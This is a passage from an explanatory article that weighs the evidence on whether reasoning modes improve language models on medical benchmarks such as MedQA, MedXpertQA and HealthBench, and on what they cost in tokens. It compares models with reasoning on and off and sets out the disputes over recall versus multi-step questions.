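# Whether reasoning modes improve language models on medical knowledge tasks, and what they cost

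## What a reasoning mode is and how medical knowledge is tested

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it writes a reply a few letters at a time, and all the text so far influences what comes next. Since late 2024, developers have been adding reasoning modes to these models. A reasoning mode is a setting, or a separate variant of the model, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, as it was trained to do. Answering with this mode off is called direct answering.

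A reasoning mode seems likely to help with diagnosis, which often depends on several findings that mean little one at a time. But much of medical knowledge consists of facts, such as which gene or bacterium causes a disease or what dose to give, and it is not clear that writing more text helps a model recall them. The extra text also takes time and electricity and costs money. People who ask a model medical questions therefore need to know how much the answers improve, and on which questions. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they test different things.

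### What the extra text does

Models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. English prose averages roughly four tokens for every three words, and a long drug name can take several. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

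A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token. If the first token of its reply is the letter of the chosen option, it has to choose between the options while it processes the question and produces that letter. Writing intermediate text first allows more computation before the answer. It also lets the model build on partial conclusions, because text it has written becomes input to every later step.

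In symbols, let *q* be the question, *a* an answer and *r* a stretch of reasoning text. The chance of a given answer is then

$$P_{\text{direct}}(a) = p(a \mid q), \qquad P_{\text{reasoned}}(a) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r).$$

Reasoning helps when the text the model is likely to write makes the right answer more probable, and it hurts when that text contains a mistake that the answer then follows. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of how medical language models reason, warns that models sometimes write incorrect intermediate steps. Reasoning also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. At most, writing about a half-learned fact may make the model more likely to recall the right association.

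### From a prompting trick to a trained habit

Reasoning modes began as a way of phrasing requests, called chain-of-thought prompting. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on arithmetic and logic puzzles if the request included worked examples, and soon afterwards that just telling the model to think step by step gave much of the same improvement. The technique works on any model and needs no training, and developers of medical models adopted it quickly. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Med-PaLM models among the adopters.

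Prompting has a limit, which Sim and Chen attribute to the fact that ordinary models aren't trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers first tried to fix this by training models to reproduce worked solutions from physicians or, much more cheaply, from a stronger model. Ren and colleagues say the stronger model is the more common source.

Reinforcement learning went further. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the approach famous, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe with its R1 model in January 2025. The core of the method is simple if the training questions have answers that a program can check:

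1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same question, reasoning included.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the successful attempts become more probable and the failures less so.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and gets three right. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a version of the method that several medical models use, the training program subtracts the group's average reward (0.375) from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.48). Each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

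This kind of reward doesn't depend on the reasoning itself, so the model learns to write whatever text tends to precede correct answers. Ren and colleagues point to AlphaMed, a medical model that developed step-by-step reasoning from rule-based rewards on multiple-choice clinical questions, without seeing any worked solutions.

Medical exams suit the method well because they come with answer keys. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 medical tests into one open suite. Eight of them, including MedQA and MedMCQA, two of the most popular medical tests, have separate training questions that developers can use with this method. Advice to a worried patient has no answer key, so training on it needs a different and less reliable grader. Models trained mostly on checkable answers may well improve most on questions that resemble exams.

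### Switches, budgets and effort levels

The first reasoning models were separate products. OpenAI offered o1 alongside GPT-4o, and DeepSeek offered R1 alongside V3. R1 and V3 share a base model but had different training afterwards, so a difference in their test results could come from the reasoning or from any other difference in training.

Hybrid models arrived in 2025, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Alibaba's Qwen3 in April. A hybrid model has one set of parameters and a switch for reasoning, so researchers can test it on the same questions with reasoning on and off. This comparison gives the cleanest available evidence of what a reasoning mode adds. The switch can be simple. When reasoning is off in Qwen3, the software inserts an empty reasoning block before the reply, and the model goes straight to its answer.

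Users can also control how much the model reasons. A thinking budget caps the number of reasoning tokens. When the model reaches the cap, it has to stop reasoning and answer from what it has written so far. Reasoning effort is a looser control with no fixed number of tokens. The user picks a level such as low, medium or high, and the model, which was trained with such labels, tends to write more at higher levels.

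Models have different default reasoning settings, which matters when comparing their scores in a league table. Warner and colleagues ran the commercial models in their default settings, which meant medium effort for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, high effort for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and no reasoning mode for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model with its reasoning mode off can still write out its steps in the visible reply if instructed to, and test prompts often include that instruction. In *MedXpertQA*, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) used chain-of-thought prompting for every model unless a model needed other handling. Warner's group added a step-by-step instruction to tests whose original prompts did not specify an output format. Published gains from a reasoning mode are therefore often gains over a model that was already writing out some of its steps.

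### One question, answered twice

The case below is shortened from one that *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) uses to illustrate MedQA, the test it introduced. The reasoning text is an illustration, not the output of any particular model.

*A 57-year-old man has had weakness of the right arm and leg for two months. The forearm is wasted and its reflexes are weak; the leg is stiff, and the big toe turns up when a doctor strokes the sole. Some relatives have had muscle trouble. Which is most likely linked to the cause: HLA-B8, HLA-DR2, a SOD1 mutation, an SMN1 mutation, or a viral infection?*

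| | Direct answering | Reasoning mode | How the provider bills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | About 100 tokens | About 100 tokens | As input |
| Reasoning text | None | "Wasting and weak reflexes in the arm suggest damage to lower motor neurons, which run from the spinal cord to the muscles. Stiffness and an upgoing toe suggest upper motor neurons, which run down from the brain. Both together, over months: ALS. SMN1 mutations cause spinal muscular atrophy, which spares the upper neurons. So does polio. HLA-DR2 goes with multiple sclerosis, which would not waste a forearm. HLA-B8 goes with autoimmune disease. Affected relatives fit familial ALS, and SOD1 is a known gene for it." (about 120 tokens) | Usually as output, even when the provider hides the text |
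| Final answer | "A SOD1 mutation." (about 6 tokens) | "A SOD1 mutation." (about 6 tokens) | As output |

Both answers are right, but the reasoned one used about twenty times as much output. Output tokens generally cost more than input tokens, so the cost of the reply grows by nearly the same factor. Real reasoning texts are usually longer, from several hundred to several thousand tokens, and contain a lot of repetition and reconsideration. If the direct answer had been wrong, such as "an SMN1 mutation", the extra 120 tokens would have been worth spending. The dispute over reasoning modes in medicine is about how often reasoning corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong.

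### Recall questions and multi-step questions

Jin and colleagues sorted the questions in MedQA into two kinds. A recall question can be answered from one medical fact. Their example is a question about which symptom belongs to schizophrenia. A multi-step question describes a patient, and answering it requires combining several findings or facts to identify the diagnosis, the best treatment, the next examination or the mechanism of the disease. The case above is multi-step because ALS has to be diagnosed before the gene can be identified. "Which gene, when mutated, can cause familial ALS?" would be a recall question with the same answer.

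Whether a question requires reasoning is easy to confuse with how difficult it is. A question about an obscure enzyme can stump nearly everyone and still test only recall, while a multi-step question about a textbook heart attack can be easy. Zuo and colleagues tried to separate the two when they labelled the questions in their own test as "Reasoning" or "Understanding", the second label covering questions that need little or no reasoning. They had GPT-4o assign the labels, gave it expert explanations for each question, and told it not to equate difficulty with reasoning. Human reviewers then checked 890 of the labels and found 39 wrong. That error rate is decent, but people checking existing labels tend to agree with them more than they would if they labelled the questions from scratch.

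The length of a question doesn't show whether it tests recall or reasoning. Some long patient descriptions contain one detail that gives away the answer, and a model that has often seen the two together can answer from that detail alone.

### The main tests

Ten test sets appear repeatedly in the evidence. They differ in format and in how much room they leave for scores to improve.

| Test | Format | Size | Room left in late 2026 |
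|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing-exam questions, four options | 1,273 | Saturated: leading models near 96% |
| MedMCQA | Short questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams, four options | 4,183 in the set evaluators normally use | Mostly saturated for leading models |
| PubMedQA | Research question plus an abstract without its conclusion; yes, no or maybe | 1,000 with expert labels, of which 500 serve as the usual test | Mostly saturated |
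| MedXpertQA (text part) | Licensing and specialty-board questions, ten options | 2,450 | Considerable: best about 71% |
| NEJM AI QA | Israeli specialist board exams in English translation, multiple choice | One exam year, 2022 | Little: leading models about 85% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | Published patient cases, multiple choice on diagnosis or next step | About 1,500 | Little: leading models about 88% |
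| MedCalc-Bench | Clinical calculations from formulas and scores | 1,100 | Considerable when models have no calculator |
| HealthBench | Health conversations; the model writes the next reply | 5,000 | Considerable |
| HealthBench Hard | The HealthBench conversations that leading models handle worst | 1,000 | Large: best about 50 out of 100 |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' conversations with a chat assistant | 525 | Considerable: best about 60 to 70 out of 100, depending on the grader |

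A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it can show little difference between them. MedQA is a clear example, since Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all score about 96% on it, each missing about 50 of 1,273 questions. The sampling error on each score is about one percentage point either way, so a reasoning mode could correct a fifth of the remaining mistakes and the gain would be hard to distinguish from noise. Some of those mistakes may also be errors in the answer key, which reasoning can't fix. Jin and colleagues collected the questions from freely accessible websites and published them in 2020, so newer models may well have been trained on them.

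Warner and colleagues also call MultiMedQA, the older suite that includes MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, mostly saturated, because it consists largely of recall that the best models have mastered. Small models, such as one a clinic might run on its own machine, are still far from the ceiling. The 71 model configurations that Warner's group ran, many of them small, averaged 78% on MedQA and 66% on MedMCQA.

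The questions in these older tests differ in length and in the information they provide. Those in *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) average about 13 tokens, which leaves little room to describe a patient, while the English questions in MedQA average about 117. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is built from medical abstracts and is closer to a reading test. One of its questions is whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The prompt includes the study's results, and the model chooses yes, no or maybe.

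Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA because models were already scoring near the top of existing tests. They had eight AI models attempt 37,543 exam questions and discarded any question that one of the more basic models answered correctly in all four attempts. They also used records of how human candidates had answered to remove easy questions, reworded the remaining ones so that models could not rely on having seen them, and expanded the text questions to ten options, which cuts the score for blind guessing from 25% to 10%. Students and trainees preparing for licensing exams average 42.6% on the text part. In May 2026, Warner's group still described the test as largely unsolved, with an average of 24% across their configurations, but this no longer fits the best models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores about 71%. Because of the filtering, the test over-represents questions that were hard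 for the models of 2024.

Unlike the other benchmarks, MedCalc-Bench requires calculating the answer with a formula instead of choosing it from a list of options. Warner's configurations averaged 44% on it without a calculator.

For each conversation in OpenAI's HealthBench sets, physicians wrote a list of criteria, some worth positive points and some negative. A language model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the reply's net points divided by the positive points available. For example, if 10 positive points are available, a reply that earns 8 but loses 4 for meeting a negative criterion scores 0.4.

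OpenAI selected the 525 cases in the Professional set from 15,079 conversations by physicians across 50 countries and 26 specialties. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent diagnosis system, reports that physician-written replies score 0.437 on the set and OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians scores 0.590. It also cautions that a company that both sells models and publishes the test has a conflict of interest.

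Under this grading, reply length and the choice of grader can both distort a comparison of reasoning on and off. Longer replies tend to satisfy more criteria, which is why *InclusionMed* (2026), another benchmark collection, reports the Professional set's length-adjusted score. If a reasoning mode also lengthens the final reply, part of an unadjusted gain may come from length alone. Warner's group replaced OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, and scores from different graders are not directly comparable. Ren and colleagues consider this dependence on the grader a general weakness of open-ended tests. They also criticize exam questions for often leaving out context that a clinician would need.

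### Where researchers disagree

Some hold that reasoning modes raise medical scores generally, and by enough to make them the sensible default. Others hold that they help only on difficult questions, mostly multi-step ones, and that the extra tokens add almost nothing on recall questions or on tests where models already score near the maximum. Sceptics hold that reasoning modes don't help, and sometimes do harm, on tasks that don't resemble exams, even if they help on exam questions.

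## The case that reasoning modes raise medical scores

The best evidence for reasoning modes comes from comparing the same model with reasoning on and off. In November 2026, researchers compared six general-purpose models this way on four multiple-choice medical tests. Every model scored higher on every test with reasoning on.

### The same model with reasoning off and on

The researchers were developing a medical model from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT and wanted to compare it with other models, including the original Gemma. Two of the six models are commercial: Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The other four are open-weight and range from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 753 billion. The table leaves out Google's commercial Gemini models because the researchers tested a different Gemini model in each mode.

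Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with reasoning off, then on.

| Model | MedXpertQA Text | NEJM AI QA | JAMA Clinical Challenge | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.45 → 62.29 | 83.63 → 85.13 | 87.20 → 88.88 | 95.85 → 96.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.55 → 59.51 | 82.39 → 85.08 | 86.41 → 87.71 | 93.75 → 96.41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.03 → 51.42 | 70.74 → 81.59 | 76.06 → 82.99 | 84.66 → 95.21 |
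| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.88 → 51.11 | 75.91 → 81.38 | 77.94 → 79.70 | 90.10 → 95.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 53.86 → 58.62 | 75.54 → 79.49 | 75.89 → 78.02 | 93.08 → 94.41 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.99 → 43.95 | 67.92 → 75.45 | 74.08 → 77.94 | 85.91 → 94.27 |
| Average gain in points | 10.0 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

The gains vary a lot between models. GLM-5.2 gains more than 21 percentage points on MedXpertQA, or about 524 more correct answers out of 2,450. Claude Opus 5 gains 1.84 points on the same test, or about 45 answers.

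Are gains like these larger than chance would produce? Models pick tokens partly at random, so a second attempt at a question can end differently from the first. To deal with this, the researchers ran each multiple-choice test ten times in each mode and averaged the scores. Averaging over runs doesn't help with the other source of luck, which is the particular questions that the test happens to contain. A rough check is to pretend that the two modes faced separate sets of *n* questions and compute the standard error of the difference between the proportions correct, *p*₀ with reasoning off and *p*₁ with it on:

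$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

On MedXpertQA, the standard error is about 1.4 points for both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. The gain is about fifteen times the standard error for GLM-5.2, but only 1.3 times for Claude Opus 5. This check is too strict, because both modes answered the same questions and much of the random variation cancels out. Still, I would not rely on any single gain for Claude Opus 5. Its gains on all four tests are better evidence.

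The models' scores are also much closer together with reasoning on. On MedQA, they span 11 points without reasoning, from GLM-5.2 (lowest) to Claude Opus 5 (highest), and about 2 points with it. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by current standards, scores higher with reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does without it. On MedXpertQA, the span shrinks from 30 points to 18.

GLM-5.2 is the most striking example of what direct answering can miss. Reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned, so GLM-5.2 must already have had most of the knowledge behind those 524 extra correct answers and failed to use it when answering directly. Part of the gain may also reflect a weak starting point, if Z.ai put little work into the model's direct answers. With reasoning off, GLM-5.2 scores 24 points below Gemma-4-31B-IT on MedXpertQA, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. With reasoning on,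 the gap is 7 points. Gemma-4-31B-IT and Claude Opus 5 answer well directly, so their gains of 4.8 and 1.8 points are probably a better guide to what reasoning adds to a model with a well-trained direct mode.

Switching the reasoning mode off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep thinking when told not to. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3 with their own off switches, and checked whether the text before the answer was empty, whether it related to the question and whether it contained explicit inference. If the direct answers in the table include some of this leftover reasoning, the gains understate how much reasoning text helps, though they still correctly measure what a user gains by turning the mode on.

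*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found smaller effects when it compared Qwen models with reasoning on and off on MedQA and on questions from Amboss, a study platform for medical students. Accuracy rose only slightly, and the paper calls the overall impact negligible. In most settings, reasoning also narrowed the set of options the models treated as plausible. It made them slightly less likely to decline to answer when allowed to. The effects differed widely between models. Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.8-27B gain 5 and 8 points on MedQA, so no single result should be generalized to all Qwen models.

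### Counting errors instead of points

A gain in percentage points can make a large improvement look small when the starting score is high. The alternative is to ask what share of the wrong answers disappears. If *e*₀ is the error rate with reasoning off and *e*₁ the rate with it on, the share removed is

$$\frac{e_0 - e_1}{e_0}.$$

Turning reasoning on lowers GLM-5.2's error rate on MedQA from 15.34% to 4.79%, a 69% reduction. That is about 61 wrong answers out of 1,273 instead of 195.

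| Model | MedQA: % wrong, off → on | Share of errors removed | MedXpertQA: % wrong, off → on | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.15 → 3.67 | 12% | 39.55 → 37.71 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.25 → 3.59 | 43% | 47.45 → 40.49 | 15% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.34 → 4.79 | 69% | 69.97 → 48.58 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.90 → 4.89 | 51% | 64.12 → 48.89 | 24% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 6.92 → 5.59 | 19% | 46.14 → 41.38 | 10% |
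| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.09 → 5.73 | 59% | 66.01 → 56.05 | 15% |

All six models gain more points on MedXpertQA than on MedQA, but reasoning removes a larger share of their errors on MedQA. The gain in points is the number of extra correct answers per hundred questions, so it can never exceed the model's starting error rate. The share of errors removed is closer to the chance that reasoning corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong. Most MedXpertQA questions that a model gets wrong without reasoning stay wrong with it, perhaps because the model lacks the knowledge, but there are so many of them that correcting even a fifth adds a lot of points.

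GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 93.75% to 96.41% on MedQA is a gain of only 2.66 percentage points, but it cuts wrong answers from about 80 to about 46, a drop of about 43%. The gain in points is more useful for deciding whether to pay for reasoning on every question, since the bill covers questions the model would have got right anyway. The share of errors removed may matter more to someone worried about the remaining mistakes.

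However, the share is unreliable when few errors remain. Claude Opus 5's 12% on MedQA reflects a net change of about six questions. The change is net because reasoning can also turn right answers into wrong ones. GLM-5.2's 134 fewer errors could come from 134 corrected answers and no new mistakes, or from 160 corrected answers and 26 new mistakes, and the averages don't show which.

Faulty questions also distort the share of errors that reasoning removes, this time by making it too low. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question about the appearance of a woman's nails that depends on a photograph missing from the text. If, for illustration, 3% of MedQA questions were faulty in this way and every model got them wrong, reasoning would have cut GLM-5.2's fixable errors from 12.34% to 1.79% of questions. That is a reduction of 85%, compared with 69% when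 all errors are counted.

### Health conversations

The same researchers ran the six models on HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | HealthBench Hard, off → on | Gain | HealthBench Professional, off → on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 → 42.26 | +3.97 | 67.94 → 69.20 | +1.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 → 36.14 | −2.45 | 62.36 → 66.45 | +4.09 |
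| GLM-5.2 | 21.29 → 23.23 | +1.94 | 41.39 → 46.34 | +4.95 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.47 → 29.19 | +1.72 | 44.47 → 52.90 | +8.43 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 → 23.80 | +0.85 | 37.92 → 41.97 | +4.05 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.72 → 35.64 | +8.92 | 41.79 → 46.90 | +5.11 |

All six models improve on the Professional set, by 4.6 points on average. Five of the six improve on the Hard set, though three of those gains are under 2 points. Across all six tests, reasoning raised the score in 35 of 36 comparisons. Because a user can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong, this record is a fair argument for leaving the mode on.

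The conversation scores are less certain than the exam scores. Each is an average of three runs instead of ten, and each run includes new replies and new grading. GPT-5 mini graded both modes, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with OpenAI's own reports, which use GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for the Professional set.

Reply length is the more serious worry, and these scores are not adjusted for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the correction that the company applies to its own results: 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on the Hard set, and 1.47 points on the Professional set. At these rates, Qwen3.8-27B's gain of 8.92 points on the Hard set would vanish if its reasoned replies were about 1,100 characters (nearly 200 words) longer, which is quite possible. Qwen3.5-397B's gain of 8.43 points on the Professional set would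 vanish if its reasoned replies were about 2,900 characters longer, which is much less likely.

GPT-5.6 Sol's direct replies averaged roughly 1,700 characters on the Hard set and 3,100 on the Professional set. In OpenAI's tests of the model, which is trained to reason before it answers, replies averaged 1,751 and 3,228 characters. If the reasoned replies in the table were about that long, the difference in length would account for less than half a point on either set, too little to explain the model's gain on the Professional set or its loss on the Hard set.

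That loss, from 38.59 to 36.14, is the only decline among the 36 results. Defenders of reasoning modes can point out that OpenAI considers HealthBench close to a noise ceiling for the strongest models, meaning that the remaining differences reflect inconsistencies in the criteria and grading more than the quality of the replies. OpenAI recommends the Professional set for comparing such models, and says that gains there have been much better at predicting gains on its other, unpublished tests. OpenAI's own results fit this. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the length-adjusted score rose from 46.2 to 60.5 on the Professional set but fell from 34.7 to 33.1 on the Hard set.

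This reply is only partly convincing. Claude Opus 5 gained almost 4 points on the Hard set in the same experiment, so the set can still show a difference between modes in a leading model. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in explaining away the fall, because it sells GPT-5.6 Sol. The fall may be noise, or reasoning may have made some of the model's answers worse, for example by leading it to drop a caution that physicians wanted. The experiment can't show which, because it had only three runs and used an automatic judge.

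Reasoning also helped in longer conversations. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) tests whether models remember and understand earlier turns in a long medical dialogue. Each reply is marked pass or fail against a criterion, and the score is the share that pass. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of three open-weight models by 3 to 6 points on average, similar to most of the gains on the Professional set.

A model may not need long reasoning to do well in health conversations, though. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a version built for quick replies, performs about as well on health as the company's frontier models. Better training of the direct mode can apparently close some of the gap that reasoning closes in other models.

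### Reasoning variants and their siblings

Six models from one experiment are limited evidence. Medmarks, by Warner and colleagues, is much broader, with 71 entries covering 61 models, some in several settings. A program can check the answers on nineteen of its tests, and the other eleven require a language model as judge.

Most of the evidence on reasoning in Medmarks comes from comparing a reasoning version of a base model with an instruct version, which is built to answer directly. As with DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the two versions differ in their later training, so the comparison is less clean than turning reasoning on and off in the same model. However, it shows whether the benefit appears across different developers and training methods.

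The tests don't all use the same metric, so Warner and colleagues compare models across them by a mean win rate. On each test, every entry plays a match against every other entry. The higher score wins 1 point, a tie gives each side half a point, and the win rate on test *d* is the average over all opponents:

$$W_d = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of opponents}}$$

An entry that beats 49 of 70 opponents, ties with 2 and loses to 19 has a win rate of 50/70, or 0.71. The overall figure is a weighted average across tests, where *N*<sub>d</sub> is the number of questions in test *d*:

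$$W = \frac{\sum_d \log(N_d)\, W_d}{\sum_d \log(N_d)}$$

The logarithmic weighting keeps the biggest tests from dominating. HEAD-QA v2, with 12,800 questions from Spanish professional exams, has 128 times as many questions as M-ARC but only about twice the weight.

A win rate measures how often a model beats the others in a ranking, so a difference of 0.03 doesn't mean 3 percentage points of accuracy. Beating an opponent by a tenth of a point counts as much as beating it by twenty points. Adding or removing models can also change the win rate.

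The table gives win rates on the 19 checkable tests for the pairs that can be compared directly. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, the Allen Institute for AI makes Olmo, and the French company Mistral makes Ministral.

| Pair | Instruct | Reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 0.569 | 0.589 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.532 | 0.559 | +0.027 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.456 | 0.507 | +0.051 |
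| Ministral 3 14B | 0.476 | 0.481 | +0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.444 | 0.438 | −0.006 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.393 | 0.374 | −0.019 |

The reasoning versions of the Qwen and Olmo models clearly outscore the instruct versions. An earlier release of the suite, Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, found the same for the smaller Olmo 3 7B, whose reasoning version scored 0.402 and instruct version 0.342. In these families, scores improved on nearly every test, and the overall improvement didn't depend on a few large gains.

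In Medmarks, models with 7 to 19 billion parameters average a win rate of 0.455, those with 20 to 40 billion average 0.502, and larger ones that still fit on a single server average 0.546. Olmo 3.1's gain from reasoning is about as large as the gap between the first two size classes, and Qwen3 30B-A3B's is a little over half the gap between the second and third. These gains are considerable for someone whose hardware can't hold a larger model.

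The gains also look larger than the noise. Warner and colleagues tested Qwen3 30B-A3B in several numerical formats that use different amounts of memory. In full precision and two 8-bit formats, the reasoning version scored between 0.559 and 0.560 and the instruct version between 0.531 and 0.532. Scores therefore varied by about 0.001 across nearly identical copies of each version, while the gap between the two versions was 0.027.

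In the same suite, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models also improved their win rates. Most of the top entries are reasoning models, but this is weak evidence because they are also among the largest and newest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the group ran without a reasoning mode, came fourth with 0.626, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at medium effort.

All of the sibling results come from the checkable tests. The group ran only 12 entries on the open-ended tests, none of them an instruct sibling, so Medmarks provides no evidence on whether reasoning improves free-text replies.

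### The Ministral exception

Mistral's Ministral models are an exception. Warner and colleagues write that the reasoning versions do worse than the instruct versions on almost all the tests, sometimes by a wide margin. In overall win rate, this holds best for the two smaller models, since the 14B reasoning version is slightly ahead of its instruct version. The deficits were larger in Sophont's earlier release, where the 3B reasoning version trailed by 0.053 and the 8B version by 0.018. The later release has more tests and more models to compare against, which may be enough to explain the change.

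The group offers several explanations but says it can't tell from its medical tests alone which are right. Training for reasoning may have overwritten the model's earlier medical knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or the model may have become too specialized in the kinds of problems it practiced on. Mistral may have trained the two versions on very different data, in which case the comparison reflects the data more than the reasoning. The reasoning versions may not have had enough training. The automatic rewards may also have been faulty, for example by favoring a habit that earned points in training but didn't help on medical questions.

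Temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens, may have affected the Ministral comparison. Following the recommended settings, the group ran the instruct versions at 0.1 and the reasoning versions at 0.7, so the reasoning versions answered with more randomness. The paired Qwen and Olmo models ran at similar or identical temperatures, so their comparisons have little or none of this difference.

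Reasoning versions also normally take much longer to run because they write more text. On the checkable tests, Qwen3 30B-A3B needed about 29 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip with reasoning and 14 without, and Olmo 3.1 32B needed 82 and 9. But the Ministral reasoning versions took less time than their instruct versions. The 14B reasoning version needed about 7 hours and the instruct version nearly 13, and the two smaller pairs show the same pattern. Computing time is only a rough proxy for the amount of text, since the group didn't have time to tune the serving software for every model. Still, it suggests that the Ministral reasoning versions wrote little extra reasoning, so they couldn't gain much from it. That would fit the explanation that they had too little training, and it would make Ministral a poor test of what reasoning does.

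## The case that the gain is confined to difficult questions

An average over a whole test doesn't show which questions produced the gain. Some researchers accept that reasoning modes raise medical scores but think that a minority of difficult questions accounts for nearly all of the rise. Their argument has three steps:

1. Most questions in medical tests ask for a fact.
2. A model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and writing more text can't change that.
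3. Reasoning therefore adds little on most questions, and its benefit comes from those that require combining several findings.

The first step is roughly right for the older tests. The second is weaker, because a model can have learned a fact and still fail to produce it when it answers without reasoning first.

### How many questions ask for a fact

The usual evidence for the first step comes from *Reasoning or Knowledge*, in which Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions of 11 biomedical tests, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA, into "knowledge-heavy" (recall) and "reasoning-heavy" (multi-step). Only 32.8% were multi-step.

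There were too many questions to sort by hand, so the group trained a classifier. They took PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical papers, and trained it further on MedXpertQA questions, 1,861 labeled "Reasoning" and 589 labeled "Understanding". An earlier version of the work, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), called these labels expert annotations, but they came from GPT-4o, so the classifier learned to imitate that model's judgment.

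The group tested the classifier on 100 held-back questions, half of each kind, and it matched the label on 81% of them. Two medically trained annotators who sorted the same questions matched the label on 79%, so the classifier is about as good as a person at this, and people often disagree about what counts as reasoning. On another 100 questions, taken from the other tests, the classifier agreed with medical annotators 85% of the time. However, a much cruder program that used only the number of words in a question was right 72% of the time on the MedXpertQA questions, so the classifier may be relying partly on length.

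These error rates make the 32.8% less precise than it looks. The 100 questions from other tests consisted of 50 that the classifier had called multi-step and 50 that it had called recall. If its mistakes were spread evenly, 15% of each group were in the wrong place, and the true share of multi-step questions would be

$$0.328 \times 0.85 + 0.672 \times 0.15 \approx 0.38.$$

If all 15 disagreements were multi-step questions that the classifier had labeled as recall, the share of multi-step questions would be about 53%. If all 15 were recall questions labeled as multi-step, it would be about 23%. The group also counted a question as multi-step only when the classifier gave it a probability above 0.75, and a lower threshold would have raised the count.

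The share also depends on the choice of tests. In MedXpertQA, 76% of the questions are labeled "Reasoning". Some recall questions in the other tests have little to do with treating people, such as one about which element causes "blind staggers" in livestock. Others are hard to classify. One asks which shoulder movement is likely to be most limited in a four-year-old boy with a raised left shoulder blade and Klippel-Feil syndrome, a fusion of bones in the neck. The classifier labels it recall, but someone who has never read the answer could work it out from anatomy.

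### Gains on recall and multi-step questions

If the argument is right, reasoning should help much more on multi-step questions than on recall questions. The largest test of this in medicine is *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026), a set of 32,603 questions from French medical exams. GPT-4o again labelled each question as recall or multi-step, and a manual check of 858 labels found 8.4% wrong.

On single-answer multiple choice, models without reasoning scored 5.49 points lower on multi-step questions than on recall questions. For reasoning models, the gap was 2.15 points. On open-ended questions, where the model writes a short answer without seeing any options, the gap was 7.79 points for models without reasoning and 7.29 points for reasoning models.

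The 2.15 is misleadingly small because three of the seven reasoning models scored below the 19% that blind guessing earned, and a fourth scored just above it. A model that gets 4% of both kinds of question right can't show much of a gap. The scores were low partly because Bazoge stopped the open-weight reasoning models after 8,192 tokens, before some had given an answer. The gap does narrow for strong models, though. It fell from 10.4 points for GPT-4o to 4.1 for o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, and from 7.5 for DeepSeek's V3 to 5.3 for its R1.

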